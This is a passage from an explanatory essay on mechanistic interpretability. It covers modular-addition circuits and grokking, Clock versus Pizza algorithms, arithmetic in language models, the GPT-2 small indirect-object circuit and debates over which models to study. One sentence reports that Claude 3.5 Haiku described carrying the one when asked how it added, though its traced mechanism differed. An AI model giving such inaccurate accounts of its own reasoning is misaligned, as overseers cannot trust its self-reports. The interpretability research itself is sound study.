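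The same steps work for a smaller modulus. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each number is a seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) from the next. The point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97, rounded. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2, and 5 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 7. The scores of all seven answers are:

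| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next best. With two, the gap grows to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other.

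Combining frequencies matters much more when there are 113 possible answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Where the model multiplies

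The first two identities multiply a property of a by a property of b, which weighted sums can't do. An attention head can, because it multiplies a value by an attention proportion and both depend on the input. In this model, the proportion that a head gives to the first number is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where α and β are constants. Two of the four heads multiply this by values at the same frequency, which produces terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The other two mainly amplify the embeddings. That covers two of the five frequencies, so the products for the other three have to come from the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues showed that cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) are present in the neurons' activations at all five frequencies, but not exactly how the ReLUs produce them.

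For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. The weights from the MLP layer to the scores reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

### Replacing the parts with formulas

If the account is right, the researchers should be able to replace parts of the model with formulas, or delete everything the account leaves out, without harm. They measured the effect on test loss:

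| Change to the trained model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the terms for a + b in those formulas | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions out of the MLP layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the model does worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. Ablations in larger models rarely separate the important parts from the unimportant ones so clearly.

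The improvements in the middle rows matter less than they seem to, because the original model already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. Cutting the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP layer caused a change of this size, nearly quadrupling the loss, but the researchers left that connection out of their explanation because accuracy didn't change. Their explanation covers nearly everything that affects the answers, but not quite everything in the network.

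### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues could now look for the algorithm in earlier snapshots of the model, using two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it measures how well the rotation algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how much the model still relies on memorization.

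For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss while restricted loss stayed high, as expected from pure memorisation. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The model was gradually coming to rely on the rotation algorithm, although ordinary training and test loss hardly moved. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights shrank sharply and the memorised answers disappeared. It had stayed high until then because the remaining memorisation interfered with the answers to new questions.

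Weight decay probably causes the change, because the rotation algorithm can produce every answer with smaller weights than memorisation needs. The models did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. Test and training performance improved together when there was enough training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) extends this into a general account in which memorising and generalising circuits compete, and Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is the generalising one.

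Understanding the mechanism revealed 8,000 passes of steady progress that someone watching only test accuracy would have missed. The measures are less useful as an early warning. The researchers took the five frequencies from the finished model. They also describe a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies, but it still requires knowing the algorithm in advance. They could not predict when the jump would come, and they acknowledged that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the measures apply only to this task.

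### Other runs, other algorithms

In four further runs with different random starts, the model learned the same algorithm with different frequencies. One run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. This is expected because a wave's frequency depends on how the numbers are labelled. If someone relabels every number by multiplying it by 3 modulo 113, all the sums stay correct, but a wave of frequency 14 in the new labels has frequency 42 in the old ones. Nothing in an untrained model favours one labelling over another, so no frequency has an advantage.

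A small change to the architecture, however, can change the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the rotation method the Clock algorithm and trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In one version, they fixed the attention so that it weighted both numbers equally. This network can't use attention to multiply. It averages the two points instead, which gives

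cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum. To double the angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This needs only absolute values, which pairs of ReLU neurons can compute. The score of answer c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the answer depends on which slice of the circle contains the average. Unlike the Clock algorithm, it can't use a single circle to add numbers that are opposite each other, because their average is always the centre. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, though their sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left,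 91.4% with three, and 100% with six.

For single circles isolated in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In networks between the two extremes, stronger attention favoured the Clock and greater width favoured the Pizza, with a fairly sharp border between the two. Both give perfect answers, so nobody could tell from a network's answers which one it uses.

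Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. Many of these networks had weakened attention, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary transformer learns the Clock. Still, they show that even a thorough analysis of a toy model may describe only one of several solutions.

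Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for something more general behind the trigonometry. They trained networks on seven groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members into a third. Numbers under addition modulo 113 form one group, and the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and the frequencies correspond to different representations.

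The proposed algorithm turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. When the matrices are rotations, the comparison gives 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the earlier formula. Chughtai and his co-authors found evidence of this algorithm for all seven groups, in both transformers and simpler networks without attention. In one network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two representations explained 85% of the variation in the scores.

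But across 50 runs on that group, networks differed in which representations they learned, how many they learned, and sometimes in the order they learned them. This is more surprising than the variation in frequencies, because the representations of this group aren't interchangeable. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, in which networks share a family of solutions but not necessarily the same features and circuits. Like Olah's group, they thought researchers should work directly on the models they care about if universality fails, and they recommended automated methods for this.

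Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that, at a higher level of abstraction, the networks all use a single algorithm. A sufficiently abstract description can cover both the Clock and the Pizza, but a researcher could not tell from it which one a given network uses.

### How language models add

Language models do ordinary base-ten addition, which they learn as a tiny part of predicting text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model answered between 77% and 98% of them correctly.

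Like the small transformer, the models represent a number by its position on circles, here with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a straight line that tracks its size. The researchers call this shape a helix. The circle of period 10 represents the last digit. For 36 + 59, rotating by 6 tenths of a turn and then by 9 tenths ends at 5 tenths, which gives the sum's last digit, 5. These periods have an obvious origin in base ten, unlike the frequencies in the small transformer.

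To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its representation of that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Using the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

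GPT-J also divides the work in a familiar way. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm in all three models, but this goes further than their experiments support, because the Pizza algorithm also produces cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The two algorithms differ only in how they combine the inputs, and Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they could not isolate that step.

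In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a very different view of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic. They found that about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama 3 8B were enough for the task. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons fire when the first number is even. Each rule adds a little to the right answer's score, and the researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

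A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, though it counted any overlap above 60% as a match. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off the neurons for several relevant rules at once lowered accuracy much more.

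The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that fires for even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that fires for sums ending in 5 follows a wave of period 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas built from such waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. The main disagreement is over whether the neurons together carry out one orderly calculation. In the small transformer they clearly do, since formulas replaced 433 neurons with no loss of accuracy, but no comparably strong result exists for the language models.

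Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used attribution graphs to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum. Another finds the last digit, using features that resemble entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The last-digit pathway does addition modulo 10, which is close to the toy task, but the graphs don't establish that it works by rotation.

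Circular representations and the division of labour between attention and MLP layers therefore also appear in at least some language models. However, the explanations of these models are less complete, and the way they learn arithmetic appears to differ. Nikankin and colleagues examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 onwards, the earliest with good arithmetic, and found that the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an older mechanism. This fits the difference in training, since the small transformer was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times and could easily memorise them first.

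These language models process each number in the experiments as a single token, except possibly Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose tokenizer Anthropic has not described in detail. A model such as Gemma 2 9B, which processes one digit at a time, also needs a way to combine digits.

### Testing whether two models share a mechanism

Researchers have compared the small transformer with language models by explaining each separately, which is slow and leaves room for disputes about what counts as the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share a mechanism without first identifying it. The method alters parts of each model that don't affect the task, producing many variants with the same mechanism. If the variants' internal representations are as similar across the two models as within one of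 them, the models probably work the same way.

Sun and Toneva tried this test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six algorithms they had written by hand. The test distinguished all six. On a sentence-completion task, it also grouped Pythia models of very different sizes together and mostly separated them from GPT-2 models, in agreement with earlier manual work. Evidence of this kind would justify studying a small model in place of a large one. They did not apply the test to addition.

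Comparing two models' internal numbers directly can mislead, even when the models share a design. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on one 70-million-parameter Pythia model to others that differed only in their random initialization. The autoencoders reconstructed the other models' activations worse than a constant guess, but worked almost as well as on the original model once he rotated the coordinates to match. He has not tested this on models with more than 10 billion parameters. Such a rotation could hide from a naive comparison that two models both use the Clock algorithm, but it could not change the Pizza algorithm into the Clock algorithm.

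## Indirect object identification: the choice of GPT-2 small instead of a toy

Researchers can find a problem small enough to solve without building a toy model, by studying one narrow behavior of a language model trained on real text. In November 2022, a team at Redwood Research tried this with GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

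GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It has 117 million parameters, about 500 times as many as the transformer that adds modulo 113. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested the model on sentences generated from 15 templates, filled with common first names, places and objects. It measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

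### Why this behaviour

The team picked IOI largely because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They expected distinct parts of the model to handle the distinct steps, and the task to depend more on a single circuit than on many loose associations. They could also easily generate sentences that differed in only one respect.

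"Interpretability in the Wild" acknowledged that a toy model would have been easier to study and would have allowed a more complete explanation. It used GPT-2 small because lessons from a real language model seemed more likely to apply to larger ones, and because the work might provide evidence that reverse engineering large models was not hopeless.

The team called its approach "streetlight interpretability" because it had chosen a behaviour that looked easy to study. They conceded that IOI was probably unrepresentative of what language models do. Earlier researchers had chosen curve detectors and attention-only transformers in the same way, but this team selected for an easy behaviour instead of an easy model. Success on IOI is evidence that researchers can trace some behaviours of a real model, but it gives little indication of how many.

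### Finding the heads by patching

To find the heads that mattered, the researchers used patching, which replaces part of a model's computation with the corresponding part from a run on another input. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. Then they ran the first sentence again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the second. If the preference for "Mary" fell, the head had been carrying information the model used.

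A head can affect the answer directly or through later heads. The team developed path patching to separate these effects. It replaces a head's output but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, while all other heads on the way keep their original outputs. They first chose the final scores as the destination, which revealed the heads that write the answer. They then looked for earlier heads that affect those heads' queries, and continued backwards towards the names.

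"Interpretability in the Wild" tested a whole circuit by knocking out everything else, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. The first attempt averaged over IOI sentences, which turned out to be a mistake. That average removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that one was, so the heads that detect repetition seemed to matter little.

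### From "John" to "Mary"

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", records that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first "John" and records its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attends to "went" and also signals where the first "John" was |
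| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", picks up these signals from the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attends to names and lowers their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Takes over from the name movers if they are knocked out |

In two-layer models, induction heads copied the token they attended to. In this circuit that token is "went", which would be useless to copy, and the heads' output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this pointer.

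The evidence for the name movers is stronger. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed 1,000 examples of names through the weights that determine each head's output. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. The researchers separated the two signals by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit the formula

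logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the heads signal the right name to avoid, 0 if they signal an unrelated name, and −1 if they signal the wrong one. For example, the heads' outputs on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can be replaced with their outputs on a sentence that begins "When John and Mary". The heads still signal "avoid John", but they now point to the place where "Mary" stands in the original, so T is 1 and P is −1. The formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the model predicted "John" over "Mary". Position therefore mattered more than the name itself, which the three-step procedure that made the task attractive does not suggest.

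### Backup heads and heads that work against the answer

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in the last three layers took over. A simple ablation would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing, but did not test this.

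The negative name movers work in almost the same way as the name movers, but they push against the right answer. The team suggested that these heads keep the model from being overconfident. If a model gives "Mary" 99% of the probability and another word follows, the loss is at least 4.6 nats, compared with at least 2.3 if it gives "Mary" 90%. When the team removed the name movers, one of the negative heads began to support the right answer.

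Neither type had appeared in the 2021 explanation of two-layer models. In a two-layer model, no head runs after the second layer, so none could have responded to the loss of an induction head in that layer. Olsson and colleagues had found that heads in small models with MLP layers can compensate for one another, but in GPT-2 small such compensation was a large part of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues kept the MLP layers active but did not analyse them. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these later layers together made the model fail. The explanation therefore has much the same gap as the one for the attention-only transformers, although here the MLP layers were present and necessary.

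### Three tests of the explanation

The team proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is knocked out.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still omit a second mechanism that does the same job. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap

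|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, the team could only try some of them. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Minimality requires that removing each head changes the score once some suitable set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads met this requirement, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original score.

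The team compared the full circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads that had no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the less complete explanation. The simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but when the team searched for the worst set to remove, it found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

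A co-author of the paper later tested the explanation with causal scrubbing, which Redwood also applied to induction heads. The model kept about half of its logit difference, and only 22% in a stricter version that preserved only direct connections between the circuit's heads. The circuit was still an unusual achievement for its time. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

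### Other sentences

Studying a real model with a narrow template has its own risk. All the model's parts are present, but the researcher sees only what they do on one kind of sentence. Knockouts replace activations with averages over the template, so they preserve whatever stays constant across it. The IOI circuit, for example, does not include whatever leads the model to predict a name next.

The circuit's reliance on repetition suggests a way to confuse the model. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The prediction succeeded, although the team admitted that one could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

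But the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the cases, where the three-step procedure would have no name left to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on similar sentences:

| Mentions of the right name | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, circuit |
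|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain because of how the researchers had isolated it. In the original template, only the second "John" needs a path through the duplicate-token and induction heads to the end of the sentence. Knocking out everything else removes that path for the second "Mary", so the isolated circuit can detect only the repetition of "John", which effectively gives it the answer.

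When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads, along with 92% and 85% of the same connections. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The heads and connections do largely carry over, but the three-step procedure still does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names.

The original templates may also involve more than one mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups according to which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. Averaging over all templates hides these groups.

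However, different circuit diagrams don't always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits' connections varied with how common the tokens were, and even between repeated searches. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

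Franco and colleagues also compared the information that heads receive, and found that heads in different groups of circuits received different signals for identifying the right name. This makes their findings harder to dismiss as a product of the search.

### How much the scores depend on the method

The 87% score depends heavily on the method of calculation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small, reasonable changes, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below zero. Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by knocking out whole heads. When Miller and colleagues knocked out connections instead, keeping the token positions that the circuit specifies, the typical score was well over 100%.

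Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Such values can arise when GPT-2 small gives the two names nearly equal logits. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* describes a run of the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one order of the names, and reports failures for a significant share of names, including Lisa.

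To find out whether one ablation method is correct, Miller and colleagues used toy transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, without any training. One of these models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention head uses each token's position. Setting the connection that carries positions to zero destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If its value is instead replaced with the value from another input, nothing changes, because positions are the same in every input, and the connection is left out of the circuit. The right circuit therefore depends on the ablation method, even when researchers know the whole algorithm.

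Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem with a common shortcut, which is to keep every connection that leaves a selected component even though the search selected only some of them. In the copying task, the shortcut raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a high score may partly reflect a lenient test.

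### The same methods at 70 billion parameters

GPT-2 small is still tiny compared with production language models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* applies the methods to a model that isn't a transformer and partially explains how it does the same task. One layer in Mamba shifts names forward by one position, somewhat as a previous-token head does.

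*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, tested circuit analysis on a much larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The paper examined how Chinchilla finds and outputs the letter matching the correct answer to a multiple-choice question after determining which answer is correct.

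Chinchilla answered 68% of the questions on a standard multiple-choice test correctly. Smaller versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing. They could not match answers to letters even when the questions required no knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues thought this was probably because such questions are rare in training text, not because the task is inherently hard. A toy model trained only on such questions might therefore learn the skill, but among the ordinary language models in this family, researchers could study it only in the large one.

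The tools transferred well. As Elhage and colleagues had described for toy transformers, the residual stream is a sum, so the researchers could calculate how much each head and MLP layer directly added to the correct letter's score. Thirty-two of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive effect. To check these 45 components, the researchers replaced their outputs with those from a question with a different correct letter. This was enough to move most of the model's performance to the new letter.

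The most important heads resemble the name movers of GPT-2 small. Earlier heads carry information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. The "correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching A, B, C or D and copy that letter.

It was harder to determine what information these heads use to pick the letter. The researchers could reduce the heads' queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three without hurting performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item", which should work for any labels. As expected, changing the punctuation between answers made no difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the particular letter that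 labels it.

Size may not be the main reason for this gap, since Wang's team had also failed to explain the position signal in a much smaller model. Both teams were better at locating the important heads than at explaining what passes between them. Lieberum's team also examined mainly the end of the circuit, treated each MLP layer as a single unit, and suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of its measurements.

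### Attention design and model size

Starting with small models makes most sense if circuits become harder to find as models grow. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention layer design matters more than parameter count. He compared three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of six or seven heads share them. Sharing saves memory, and he notes that most leading models do something similar.

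For each model, Venkatesh switched off the most important heads in turn until performance had fallen by 80%. He did this for IOI, for induction on random tokens, and for recalling facts such as capital cities:

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
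| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The numbers do not rise steadily with size in either family, which is some evidence against a simple link between size and difficulty. The comparison between the families is less convincing than it looks because, by Venkatesh's own account, switching off one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it. One step in a Qwen model may therefore affect six or seven heads, more than the two to five that were enough to disrupt IOI in Pythia. Six steps in Qwen2.5-7B could affect as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 for induction in the largest Pythia model. Only the difference in factual recall is clearly too large for this sharing to explain.

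Even there, the single critical head may not be a circuit for recalling facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer for both facts and IOI. Removing a head that early could disrupt all later computation, and Venkatesh does not report whether it also harms unrelated abilities. He found that removing a random head from a middle layer did not harm IOI, which rules out the possibility that removing any head would do so, but not that removing a first-layer head disrupts the model generally.

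Other details of Venkatesh's study call for caution. He ranked the heads for IOI on only 20 sentences, and the models' average preference for the right name was 0.29 to 1.37, much weaker than in GPT-2 small. He found no working induction in Pythia-160M, although Yin and Steinhardt had measured similar induction scores across models from 70 million parameters upwards. He also reports in his text that breaking factual recall in the smallest Qwen model took eight steps, but lists one step in his table.

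The two families also differ in training data, training methods and tokenization, so the attention design may not be the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says settling the matter would require training matched models with and without shared keys and values. His largest models are also only a tenth of Chinchilla's size. Counting critical heads doesn't measure how well anyone can explain what those heads do, and that explanation remained incomplete for Chinchilla.

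## The arguments over which models to study

Researchers have variously argued that two-layer transformers, GPT-2 small or Chinchilla are the right models to study. They disagree partly about the evidence, but also about what they want from interpretability and how soon they will need it.

### Small pieces and small models

Neural networks are easy to misunderstand, and researchers disagreed a good deal about them, so it was hard to know which claims to trust. Olah was responding to this problem when he called small pieces of networks an "epistemic foundation" on 80,000 Hours. His standard was to understand a part well enough to write its weights by hand, as his group had done with curve detectors, because a claim that passes this test is hard to dispute.

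Olah gave several reasons for thinking that the method could work on much larger networks. Large models might be easier to understand in some respects. Recurring patterns also reduce the work. For example, one explanation covers every rotated copy of a curve detector. If the stakes were high enough, society might pay for a great deal of human labour to audit a network. Small circuits could also help researchers study larger structures, which he compared to tissues in a body.

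This argument supports studying small pieces of a model, but it doesn't by itself favour small models. The curve detectors are a small piece of a network trained for a real task. An attention head in a two-layer transformer is also a small piece, but the model around it lacks most of what a production model has.

Neel Nanda argued for studying toy language models in his list of 200 open problems for newcomers to the field. He thought researchers might find circuits that recur in larger models, as induction heads do, and might also learn how to reverse engineer transformers. He was less sure of the second benefit. He had learned from the 2021 paper to think of the residual stream as the central object, and that idea carried over well, but some techniques worked less well outside toy models. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify a lot of exploration, as long as people kept testing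 whether it did.

Some of his proposed projects would test this in small steps. One was to check whether adding an MLP layer to a one-layer model fixes mistakes like "keep in bay". Another was to find a task that a model can do only with one more layer, then look for the circuit responsible. Projects like these could show where an explanation stops working, which going straight from a two-layer model to a commercial one can't do.

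Toy models also let researchers test new methods with little effort. A new technique is often too crude at first to justify much work, and researchers can drop it if it later fails on larger models. But these tests may reject good methods. Anthropic's researchers found tiny digit classifiers inscrutable, so someone who had insisted on success with them first might never have studied curve detectors.

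### One trained model as an organism

Olah also argued for studying networks that already work. He told 80,000 Hours that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could translate text and classify images, biologists would fight each other for the right to study it. Trained networks can do these things, and nobody can write a program by hand that does them. Toy models are less interesting in this respect, because a short program can do tasks like adding two numbers or copying a repeated phrase.

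One of his examples was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Its early layers had many of the same features as other image models, but near the end his group found neurons unlike any it had seen before. One responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Toy models can surprise people too, as when one turned out to use rotations to do modular addition. But the surprise there is in how the model does a task the researcher chose, and few people would have thought to design a task that required the yellow neuron.

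Studying a single network for years is most useful if other networks resemble it. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, but treated the resemblance as unproven. The evidence from CLIP is mixed. Its early layers resembled those of other models, but its late layers, which held its most abstract concepts, didn't. An auditor would probably care more about those concepts than about edges and curves.

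The usual comparison between models and biological organisms also leaves out how quickly models change. A team that spends years on one model may finish after everyone has stopped using it. Anthropic's later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku partly avoids this problem because the researchers traced particular behaviours instead of trying to catalogue the whole model. Their work was less thorough than the InceptionV1 project, but it produced results on a model that people were using.

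### Judging methods by what they help people do

Räuker and colleagues called interpretability research "largely unproductive" because it had given engineers few useful tools. They noted that many successes of circuit analysis came from toy models and took intensive work by experts. They argued that a small network that does a simple task has few practical uses, and that an engineer can sometimes replace it with a simpler program that anyone can read.

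Methods can also fail to scale to harder tasks. Capsule networks, for example, are easier to interpret because of their design and do very well on handwritten digits, but at the time of the survey they had not become competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Räuker and colleagues therefore asked researchers to test their methods at larger scales and report how much computing power the methods needed.

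Their complaint about hand-picked examples applies to models of every size. A paper that shows only its best cases makes a method look better than it is. It may also steer the field towards methods that explain simple processes and fail on complex ones. They proposed testing methods on random or deliberately difficult cases, and stating plainly when a method works only some of the time.

Anthropic's later papers did some of this. One included blind scoring of random features from the one-layer transformer, and another reported that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts.

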